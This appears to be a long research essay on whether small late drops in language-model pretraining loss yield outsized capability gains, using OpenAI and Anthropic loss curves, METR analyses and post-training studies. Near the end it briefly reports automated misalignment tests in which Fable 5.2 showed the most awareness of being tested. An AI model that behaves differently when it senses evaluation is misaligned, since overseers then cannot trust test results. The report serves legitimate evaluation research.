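Veličković and colleagues also prove that if a transformer, the standard design for language models, predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, then under certain technical conditions there is another sequence that it gets wrong despite a very low perplexity. Low perplexity therefore does not guarantee a correct answer, although the proof does not show how often such sequences occur in practice.

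### The shape of the curves

An S-shaped curve can reconcile most of these results. On a given test, scores stay near the level of guessing while the loss is high, rise steeply over some range of loss, and flatten once the model gets most questions right. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, scores on MMLU and GSM8K were flat at first and then began to rise. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, showed signs of flattening at the top of the curve, with the average model already above 80 percent.

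Averaging such curves across several tests can produce a nearly straight line. The table uses invented S-curves for an easy test, steepest at a loss of 2.3, and a hard test, steepest at 1.9.

| Loss | Easy test | Hard test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| 2.4 | 27% | 1% | 14% |
| 2.2 | 73% | 5% | 39% |
| 2.0 | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 1.8 | 99% | 73% | 86% |

As loss falls from 2.4 to 1.8, the two tests' average rises by 22 to 25 points at each step, although neither test improves steadily. An individual benchmark can also look linear if all the models fall on the steep middle part of its curve. If most of the models are still on the lower half, the curve bends upward, as Xuyang and colleagues found for code.

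On any one test, the rate claim tends to hold in the lower half of the curve and fail in the upper half. The steepest point depends on the test's difficulty, and these experiments do not link it to the entropy floor. Late reductions in loss would bring unusually large gains on tests that are still in the lower half of their curves when loss is already low. It is not known whether enough valuable tasks are like that, because none of the experiments on ordinary text measured models at a known, small distance from the floor.

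## The loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies rarely reveal the pretraining losses of their best models, so the experiments on language models described above used small or openly available ones. But in late 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models on November 22, and Kaplan published Anthropic's on December 4.

The new figures give the rate claim little support. In 2026 OpenAI's loss fell several times faster than before, but broad measures of capability kept rising at about their earlier pace. The best evidence for the claim is that OpenAI's models began to produce important new mathematics only at very low losses.

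### OpenAI's curve

The loss figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The rest come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. All the losses are on held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. The last column gives scores on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic also applied to OpenAI's released models.

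| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | Unknown |

The loss fell very unevenly. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had almost the same loss as GPT-4. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was larger. The loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3. The drop of 0.029 nats from GPT-6.2 Astra to the internal model is about as large as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

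Pachocki links mathematical ability to a particular loss. According to overfeed.news, a model with a loss of about 0.76 "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics", and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7. According to 机器之心, OpenAI also found that as the loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning.

The flat stretch could easily be mistaken for the entropy floor. Anyone who fitted a floor to the losses at the end of 2025 would probably have put it not far below GPT-4.5's 0.876, but within a year OpenAI had a model at 0.732, which is 0.144 nats lower. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without the compute figures, outsiders can't fit a scaling law to the points and can infer only that the floor for this code is no higher than 0.732.

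### Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 make the most useful pair for estimating what a lower loss is worth, because neither model reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 nats lower and an AECI score 10 points higher:

10 ÷ 0.028 ≈ 357 points per nat, or about 3.6 points per 0.01 nats.

A reduction of 0.028 nats raises the typical probability of the correct token by only 2.8 percent. When Epoch AI launched its index, 10 points corresponded to a fourfold increase in METR's time horizon. If that conversion holds for AECI, a very small improvement in prediction came with a large gain in capability, as we would expect if the value claim were true.

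GPT-4.5 differed in more than loss, though. It was a larger model, and it came out nine months later, so it probably also had better post-training. Better post-training can add several points. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, for example, scored 2.9 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same loss. Size may matter too, since Liu and colleagues found that larger models can do better on tasks than smaller ones with equal loss.

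The rate claim is about how the slope changes, so testing it requires a second pair of models. The second estimate has to come from reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 had a loss of 0.902 and an AECI score of 149. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 27.4 points while the loss fell by 0.141 nats. That is 1.9 points per 0.01 nats, about half the earlier figure.

The table shows how large the gain from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have been if the relationship between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had continued. The middle rows use a simple version of the rate claim, in which each halving of the reducible loss adds the same number of points, and are calculated for two possible loss floors.

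| Assumption | Gain from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| Constant gain per nat | 50 points |
| Constant gain per halving, floor at 0.60 | 65 points |
| Constant gain per halving, floor at 0.70 | 81 points |
| Actual | 27 points |

The actual gain is well below what even a constant gain per nat would predict. It probably also overstates the effect of the lower loss, because OpenAI had 19 months after o3 to improve its post-training.

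Still, the prediction depends on how much of the first pair's gain came from lower loss. If lower loss accounted for 5.4 of the 10 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and other improvements for the rest, the first slope would also be 1.9. The later slope would need a similar correction, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how large either correction should be. So the two pairs don't show the gain per nat rising, though they don't prove that it fell.

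### A break in the loss but not in capability

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, plotted 13 OpenAI models by release date and fitted two connected straight lines to their losses, leaving the unreleased internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio ranges from roughly four to ten in METR's analysis, depending on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

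METR found no matching break in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own capability index. To see why that matters, suppose that capability depends only on loss. Then

capability gained per year = capability gained per nat × nats removed per year.

The loss is the same just before and just after the break, so the first factor is too. The second factor jumps sevenfold, so the product does as well. Smoothly rescaling the capability index doesn't remove the jump, because it stretches both sides of the break equally. The rate claim implies that the first factor also rises in the months after the break, so capability growth should speed up even more.

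Capability also depends on post-training, which makes the expected break smaller. The next table starts from 14 points a year, the pace at which the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen since September 2024. It assumes that everything except the loss kept contributing as before, and that points on the two indices are equal. A higher starting pace would raise all the totals by the same amount, so the size of the jump would not change.

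| Points per 0.01 nats | Yearly gain from loss before the break | Yearly gain from loss after | Total yearly gain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 8 | 56 | 62 |
| 1.9 | 4 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 21 |

At the slope between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, OpenAI's models would have been about 36 points above their old trend by November 2026. That gap would be hard to miss, because it is much larger than the uncertainty in a score such as GPT-5.2's, which Epoch AI puts at 152 with a range of 149 to 157. Only the bottom row, where a lower loss raises the score very little, gives a change small enough to go unnoticed in nine months of noisy scores.

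The rate claim could still be true if gains from other sources slowed just as the loss began to fall quickly. This is plausible, since the best score on Epoch AI's index had already begun to rise faster in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. If the gains from reasoning were running out by early 2026, better pretraining could have made up the difference and kept total gains on trend. METR similarly suggests in a note that models also differ in how effectively they use long outputs. But this explanation requires two large changes to cancel almost exactly, and it shows only why the data might not reveal a rate effect, not that there is any reason to believe in one.

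### New mathematics at a loss of 0.76

A benchmark index may be a poor measure of late gains in capability. Important new mathematical results are valuable in themselves, and according to Pachocki, OpenAI's models began to produce them at a loss of about 0.76. The loss fell by about 0.23 nats from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and these results appeared only in the second half of that fall, after GPT-4.5.

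If capability means the number of important open problems a model can solve, the rate claim fits this record well. The gain was close to zero for years, then became large within a small range of loss, and it mattered far more than one would expect from 0.1 nats. According to Techkoll, OpenAI announced in early December that an AI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. This famous conjecture holds that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also matches it in the finer sense needed for calculus.

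The late arrival of such results is weaker evidence about how models improve, because a single error invalidates a proof. If a proof has 200 steps and the chance of an error at each step falls from 3 percent to 1 percent, the chance of a correct proof rises from 0.2 percent to 13 percent. A jump like this supports the value claim but not the depth claim.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra also differed in more than their loss. OpenAI had learned to train models to reason at length before answering, and GPT-4.5 never had that training. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) infers from the labels on OpenAI's chart that one of the major results, a proof, came from either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining, so the loss would be the same in either case.

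A fair test would give GPT-4.5's base model the same post-training and computing time as a late 2026 model, then test it on the same problems. If it solved none of them, the lower loss would explain most of the newer model's success. If it solved half, the threshold at 0.76 would mostly reflect the later models' post-training and computing time. Pachocki also identified the threshold after seeing the results, and one series of models from one company can't show whether other series have a similar threshold.

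### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan's figures go back to the first Claude model and include three internal models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's units differ from OpenAI's, so its 0.25 can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.76. The table gives selected points as 机器之心 reported them, except for the date of Fable 5.2, which the outlet puts in September. Anthropic released that model on November 9, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*.

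| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
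| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss fell by 28 percent from Claude 1 to its last internal model, and OpenAI's fell by 26 percent from GPT-3.5 to its internal model. Anthropic's curve has a flat stretch because the next two Sonnet models after Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same loss.

A company's public products can lag behind its research. In August 2026 Anthropic already had a model with almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released by early December. Its November internal model had a loss 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2's and scored 6.9 points higher. Kaplan confirms that the model with the lowest loss is the strongest one Anthropic uses internally.

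It is less clear whether Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster in 2026. It fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5.2 in November, which is nearly the same rate. If the November internal model is used as the endpoint instead, the 2026 rate doubles to 0.043 a year. The faster decline could also have begun with Mythos Preview itself, but the table has no models from the year before it, so this can't be checked.

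According to Techkoll, METR, which could see the full chart, thinks that Anthropic's loss did fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks the difference is partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat beforehand, which makes its return to progress look dramatic, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

The 2026 models allow a rough check of the rate claim, in Anthropic's own units.

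| Step | Fall in loss | Gain in AECI | Points per 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | 0.013 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| Internal, August to September | 0.007 | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| Internal, September to November | 0.006 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

These slopes are about equal. Rounding alone could put the last one anywhere between 6.4 and 9.0, so nobody could detect a modest rise or fall. The three internal models also span only about 5 percent in total loss.

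Post-training adds more noise to the relationship between loss and score. The August internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored lower, and Fable 5.2 beat it by 3.6 points with nearly the same loss. A 3.6-point difference is most of the gain from one internal model to the next.

The timing of Anthropic's capability gains is more consistent with a link between loss and capability than the timing of OpenAI's. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that nostalgebraist began in 2024, compares when each company's scores on Epoch AI's index started to rise faster. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, well over a year before its loss began to fall steeply. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, only months before Mythos Preview, so its capability may have started rising faster at around the same time as its loss started falling faster.

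But nostalgebraist explains the second doubling more simply, as the same jump from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic reached later. If that is right, the change in how fast each company's models gained capability had little to do with the loss.

### How far to trust the figures

All of this depends on whether OpenAI's losses measure what they seem to. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

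A small test set matters most when the difference in loss is small. If the difference between two models' losses has a standard deviation of 1 nat across tokens, its average over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.01 nats. That is about a third of the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and the gap between GPT-4o and o3 would be too small to distinguish from noise. The fall of more than 0.1 nats in 2026 would still be more than ten times the standard error. The true errors would be larger, though, because code is repetitive and neighboring tokens aren't independent.

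The choice of text is a more serious problem. Ord also objects that OpenAI measures its loss on code, while recent training focuses more on code. A developer who doubles the share of code in its training text will lower the loss on code even if the model learns nothing else of value. Patel and Han treat this kind of problem as obvious, and in their experiments they declined to compare models by loss on a fixed dataset because the models had trained on different data.

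If Ord is right, METR found a mismatch because OpenAI's models got much better at predicting code in 2026 but improved at their usual pace in everything else, so a broad index shows no break in capability. Loss on general text might not have fallen any faster than before, in which case the absence of a break would not be evidence for or against the rate claim.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this. He measured the base-model losses of 19 open reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all of it published after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three kinds of text were closely correlated. A formula in which the predicted score changes by one fixed amount per nat of loss and another per month of release date explained 90 percent of the variation in the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. It worked about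 equally well with any of the three kinds of text.

That is reassuring about code in general, and a good fit with a constant gain per nat is mild evidence against the rate claim. It is less reassuring about OpenAI's chart. Ivanov's models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and size differences that large will produce a strong correlation between losses on almost any two kinds of text. One company could still have shifted its training toward code in early 2026 and moved its loss on code well away from its loss on other text. OpenAI's test text also comes entirely from one company's codebase, so it is narrower than code in general, and Ivanov found weaker correlations between some individual datasets.

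Mowshowitz's concern about the tokenizer applies to an earlier part of the curve. With GPT-4o, OpenAI expanded its vocabulary from about 100,000 to about 200,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer tokens, with a higher loss on each.

If the new tokenizer needs 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.91/0.95, or 0.958. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement of about 6 percent, which the chart would not show. If OpenAI didn't correct for the switch, the chart understates the improvement before 2026, and METR's ratio of seven is too high.

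However, the tokenizer switch can't explain the steep fall in 2026. For a new tokenizer alone to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.761, it would have had to split the code into about 20 percent more tokens, whereas the one OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o splits it into fewer. Unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, tokenizer differences also don't affect the comparisons of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 and of o3 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

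### Whether OpenAI was catching up

Even if the figures are sound, the break may reflect weak progress before 2026 more than exceptional progress afterwards. gw argues that METR should have treated this as the default explanation. In gw's account, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, OpenAI had a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

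The timing fits METR's break. gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 were five or six months apart, and outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months. That leaves enough time for OpenAI to fix its problems, apply the accumulated research and then use computing power it couldn't use well before. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened.

Evidence from before the break supports the same conclusion. The 2025 essay *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* judged that GPT-5 probably did not have a substantially better base model than its predecessors, and that pretraining seemed to bring weaker returns than before. Pachocki, however, calls the recent progress an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining. Both accounts can be true, because real advances can accumulate while a company is unable to use them.

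The losses support the idea of catching up in one way. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached with a larger model. Counting from GPT-4.5, the lowest released loss fell from 0.876 to 0.761 in 21 months, or about 0.066 a year. That is three times METR's rate for the years before 2026, instead of seven times.

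If the fall in loss is spread over a longer period, it also conflicts less with the capability indices. At 3.6 points per 0.01 nats, a fall of 0.066 nats a year would add about 24 points a year from the loss alone. That is still more than the total rise in Epoch AI's index, which is 14 points a year since September 2024, or 16.6 in the Epoch AI figure that Ivanov cites. At 1.9 points per 0.01 nats, the fall would add about 13 points a year. That is less than either trend, but it leaves little of the rise to be explained by two years of progress in reasoning and post-training.

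## Capability gains without a fall in loss

Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, OpenAI's models gained 22 points on AECI, Anthropic's in-house capability index, while their loss fell by only 0.002 nats. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Capability can therefore rise substantially for reasons other than small late reductions in loss, and nobody can measure the effect of those reductions without first separating it from the effect of post-training. The two may also reinforce each other, since small experiments suggest that a model with lower loss often, but not always, gains more from the same post-training.

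### Equal loss, rising scores

The losses and AECI scores below are Kaplan's, as 机器之心 reported them. The last column gives Epoch AI's public scores for the same models. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss in different units.

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
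| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

The two indices agree to within about two points. Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 118 to 131 for GPT-4o and 140 to 144 for o1, so noise can't explain the gap between the two models.

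GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 nats lower. At that rate, a gain of 22 points would require a fall of about 0.06 nats. Dividing o3's gain by its fall in loss, without accounting for post-training, would give 110 points per 0.01 nats, about thirty times the figure for GPT-4.5. Ignoring post-training also distorts, though less severely, every other comparison between models that differ in both loss and post-training.

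Kaplan uses these figures to argue against basing limits on loss alone. Any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher.

Scores rose 10.5 points across Anthropic's three Sonnet models in eight months, while loss stayed the same. Most of that gain, 7.6 points, came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's first model that could reason at length before answering.

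The jump is not always so clear. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, has the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI scores R1 at 139.3 and the March 2025 version of V3 at 136.5, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. That version of V3 came out two months after R1, so DeepSeek had time to improve its post-training.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Companies measure the loss before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning can't lower it, however much the model improves.

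Some of the added ability was already present in the base model but unreliable. In an invented example with 100 problems, the base model has a 20 percent chance of solving each of 60 problems and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt at each problem, it solves 12 percent on average (its pass@1). With 16 attempts at each, it solves about 58 percent at least once (its pass@16). If reinforcement learning raises its chance on the 60 problems to 90 percent, pass@1 rises to 54 percent, but pass@16 rises only to about 60 percent.

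Longer reasoning also lets a model calculate more. The model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps increases the total and gives it earlier results to build on, as in the long sums that Sinha and colleagues set. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed accuracy on AIME, a hard high-school mathematics competition, rising from about 20 to 80 percent as the compute used for answering grew a hundredfold. For the same proportional increase, compute used for reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about half as much.

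Part of the improvement comes simply from giving a final answer more often. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined problems that two base models with 1.5 billion parameters rarely solved, succeeding in at most 25 of 256 attempts. One of the models often failed to give a final answer, and reinforcement learning corrected this. That model's scores rose more on problems where it had failed this way more often, although the correlation was only 0.26.

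Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and more compute at inference all arrived within the same few months. Trends over time therefore can't show how much each one contributed.

### How fast scores rise at a fixed loss

Ivanov estimated the contribution of everything except the loss across many developers. He took all the reasoning models for which he could find both an ECI score and the base model, leaving out only DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. The remaining 19 open-weight models came out between January 2025 and July 2026. He adjusted their losses so that they didn't depend on the tokenizer, and fitted

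ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date.

The formula explained 90 percent of the variation in scores (R² of 0.90). The coefficient c, which is the yearly rise in scores that the formula predicts if the loss stays the same, was 6.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best score among open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year over this period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 percent as fast, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. Some variations on the analysis, such as using models from a single lab, changed the estimate more than others, but 52 percent was always within the margin of error.

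Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. At these rates, a 20-point gain would take 2.9 years with a cap and 1.5 years without one. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially under a real cap, which would give companies a strong incentive to shift their effort to post-training.

The other half of the trend does not isolate the effect of lower loss on capability. The release date in the formula stands for everything that improved over time, including post-training, longer reasoning and better test setups. If newer models also tend to have lower losses, the fit may attribute some of the effect of those improvements to loss, or some of the effect of loss to release date.

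Ivanov's finding that a formula with a constant gain per nat fits well is only mild evidence against the rate claim over the range of losses tested, because a straight line can also closely fit a strongly curved relationship. Suppose the 19 models' reducible losses were spread evenly over a fourfold range and each halving added the same number of points. The gain per nat would then be four times as large at the lowest loss as at the highest, yet a straight line would still explain about 97 percent of the variation in scores. A better test would be to add a curved term to the formula and check whether the fit improves.

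### How well models use extra output

OpenAI's capability scores kept to their trend in early 2026 even though its loss began to fall about seven times as fast, a mismatch described by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham. A fixed yearly gain from post-training doesn't explain this. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a METR research note of December 5, 2026, which Techkoll summarizes. They think models differ in how effectively they use extra output tokens, as well as in the quality of their base models. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index allow models to produce different amounts of output, so improving either one of these raises the score.

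The invented scores below show how this could hide a break in the loss.

| Model | Score with 1,000 tokens | Points per tenfold increase in output | Score with 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning training | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Reasoning training, same loss | 40 | 15 | 70 |
| Reasoning training, lower loss | 60 | 15 | 90 |

The score in the last column rises by 20 points at each step, although loss falls only at the second step. The break would show up in the short-answer column, which stays flat and then jumps.

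If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI's models, when limited to short answers, should score about the same from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and then improve quickly in 2026. OpenAI's finding that models can do more without written reasoning as their loss falls is some evidence for this. However, METR publishes such notes as unfinished work, with less review than its reports. The hypothesis also works only if progress in using long outputs slowed just as the loss began to fall faster.

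If the hypothesis is right, late reductions in loss could be more valuable than the indices indicate, because a model that needs fewer tokens for the same task is cheaper and faster to run. This would not show that late reductions bring disproportionately large gains in capability, since a constant gain per nat would produce the same pattern.

### Whether a better base model gains more

In the invented table, a lower loss adds 20 points at every answer length. The benefit would be larger if a lower loss also increased the points a model gains from reasoning or reinforcement learning. This would revive the rate claim in a new form, with late reductions in loss improving capability mainly through post-training.

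The most direct test uses chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games, then on examples of reasoning that list possible continuations of a game and end with the chosen move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

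During the early part of reinforcement learning, before scores level off, they describe each model's progress as

score = score at a reference amount of compute + B × log₁₀(compute ÷ reference amount).

Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The loss measured how well the models predicted the moves of ordinary players, including blunders, but it also predicted how well they would learn to find the best move. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster, as B, the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute, grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

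Combined with a scaling law, the second result implies a version of the rate claim. For a network of fixed size, each halving of the part of the loss due to limited text requires increasing the amount of text by the same factor, about 12 on the Chinchilla fit. Each halving would therefore add the same amount to B but remove half as many nats as the one before, so the increase in B per nat would double each time.

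This argument is suggestive, but it has three weaknesses. Scores can't exceed 100 percent, so B can't keep growing. Longer pretraining could also help reinforcement learning for reasons largely unrelated to the loss. The largest pretraining run in the main sweep used only about one nine-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute.

Even with a higher B, pretraining is not always the best use of compute. Shen and colleagues split a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the budget was small, the best split gave almost all of it to pretraining. As budgets grew, further pretraining brought smaller gains, and for the 20-million-parameter model the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent.

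Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 for every model, but for the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Using the same compute for pretraining could raise pass@16 more. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could raise the probability of correct moves that had started near zero, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

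Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Versions pretrained for longer again reached higher scores and improved faster. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to chess, although they tested only one model size.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes a similar experiment that applied reinforcement learning to models at early stages of pretraining. Base models with higher pass@k also had higher pass@k after reinforcement learning, but this does not show that they gained more. If a weak model improved from 20 to 50 percent and a stronger one from 40 to 65, the pattern would hold even though the stronger model gained less.

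A large effect of this kind is hard to see among OpenAI's released models. From GPT-4o to o3, AECI scores rose at about 24 points a year with almost no change in loss. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, they rose at about 17 points a year, although the loss fell by 0.141 nats. The comparison favors the earlier period because it included the one-time switch to reasoning. But if a lower loss had greatly increased the returns to post-training, scores should have risen faster in 2026, and METR found no such acceleration.

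According to 机器之心, Anthropic post-trained four models together and then ran automated tests for misaligned behavior, in which lower scores are better. Scores improved with the strength of the base model, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested. Even if the result holds up, it concerns behavior and doesn't show that capability responds the same way.

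### What post-training needs from a base model

Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model produces one. Common methods sample several attempts at each problem and train the model on the differences in reward, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. The table assumes 16 attempts at a problem that has only one correct answer, which is 500 tokens long.

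| Loss per answer token (nats) | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 16 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0138 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.0092 | 1% | 15% |
| 0.0046 | 10% | 81% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Each step lowers the loss by the same 0.0046 nats, but the middle one turns a problem that is usually useless for training into one that is usually useful. A small fall in loss could therefore make many problems usable for reinforcement learning at once. This is the most plausible mechanism for the revived rate claim, though the benefit on any given problem levels off once the model succeeds often enough.

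The loss in the table is the loss on a particular correct answer, and the average over many answers can mislead. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that post-training depends on *coverage*, which is whether a model gives good answers enough probability to turn up within a realistic number of attempts. To measure it, they compare the model with the source of its training text, which they assume contains good answers. For N attempts, they calculate

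the share of the source's answers for which (probability under the source ÷ probability under the model) is at least N.

Coverage is better when this share is smaller. The reducible loss is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can be low even if a few predictions are terrible, as long as many others are good. In the invented example below, each problem has one correct answer, and losses are summed over the whole answer.

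| Model | Loss per answer | Average loss | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 nats on every problem | 2.5 | 8% | Over 99.9% |
| B | 0 on 90% of problems, 20 on the rest | 2.0 | 90% | 90% |

Model B has the lower loss and does far better on a single attempt. But on a tenth of the problems it would need about 485 million attempts to find the answer, so reinforcement learning on those problems would almost certainly never have a correct answer to reinforce. Model A produces some correct answers to every problem, and reinforcement learning can build on those.

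Chen and colleagues prove that the loss limits how bad coverage can be. If D is the average reducible loss over a whole answer, reducing the share of failures to ε takes at most roughly e^(D/ε) attempts. For D = 2 nats and ε = 10 percent, the limit is e^20, or about 485 million attempts, which is the number Model B needs. Halving D would reduce the limit to e^10, or about 22,000. If models were usually near this limit, small reductions in loss would be very valuable for post-training.

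Models usually seem to do much better than the limit. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a reasoning task about graphs, D grew in proportion to the length of the answer, but coverage did not get worse. The models therefore needed far fewer attempts than the limit allowed, and there was much less room for a lower loss to bring improvement.

The same experiment is also evidence that a lower loss is not always an improvement. As training continued, the loss relative to the source kept falling, but coverage sometimes got worse. The version of the model with the lowest loss performed worse over many attempts than the version chosen through a series of head-to-head comparisons designed to favor coverage.

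Even detailed measurements of the base model may not predict what reinforcement learning will add. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* reports that separate reinforcement learning runs tended to improve performance on the same rarely solved problems. The results of existing runs predicted these gains better than signals available beforehand, such as the base model's success rate and the probability it gave to correct solutions written by a larger model. A company's experience with earlier post-training may therefore be a better guide to future gains than the loss.

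### When longer pretraining makes a model harder to improve

More pretraining can also make a model perform worse after post-training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) calls this effect *catastrophic overtraining* and finds it in models of several sizes and designs. As pretraining continues, the model becomes more sensitive to changes in its parameters, so later training does more damage to what it has already learned.

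According to the paper's theoretical analysis, the damage is worst when the later task differs from what the model learned in pretraining. In that case, it may be inevitable even if developers limit how far the parameters can move. This may explain why Shen and colleagues saw only benefits from longer pretraining. They trained models on chess games and then chess puzzles, or on mathematical text and then mathematics problems, so the two stages were closely matched. They also used reinforcement learning, while the overtraining results mainly concern fine-tuning on examples and simple disturbances of the parameters.

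The risk is greatest for small models trained on very large amounts of text, which is how developers usually make models that need little compute to run. A large network and a small one trained for much longer could reach the same loss, but the large network may be the better starting point for post-training.

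## Whether the loss gives warning of new abilities

Anyone who wants warning of a new ability has to forecast both the next model's loss and what a model with that loss will be able to do. Developers are good at forecasting the loss as long as they keep their training method fixed. They can often forecast the score on a familiar test too, once smaller models have begun to solve some of its problems. Nobody has a track record of forecasting which unfamiliar abilities will appear at which loss.

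### Forecasting the loss

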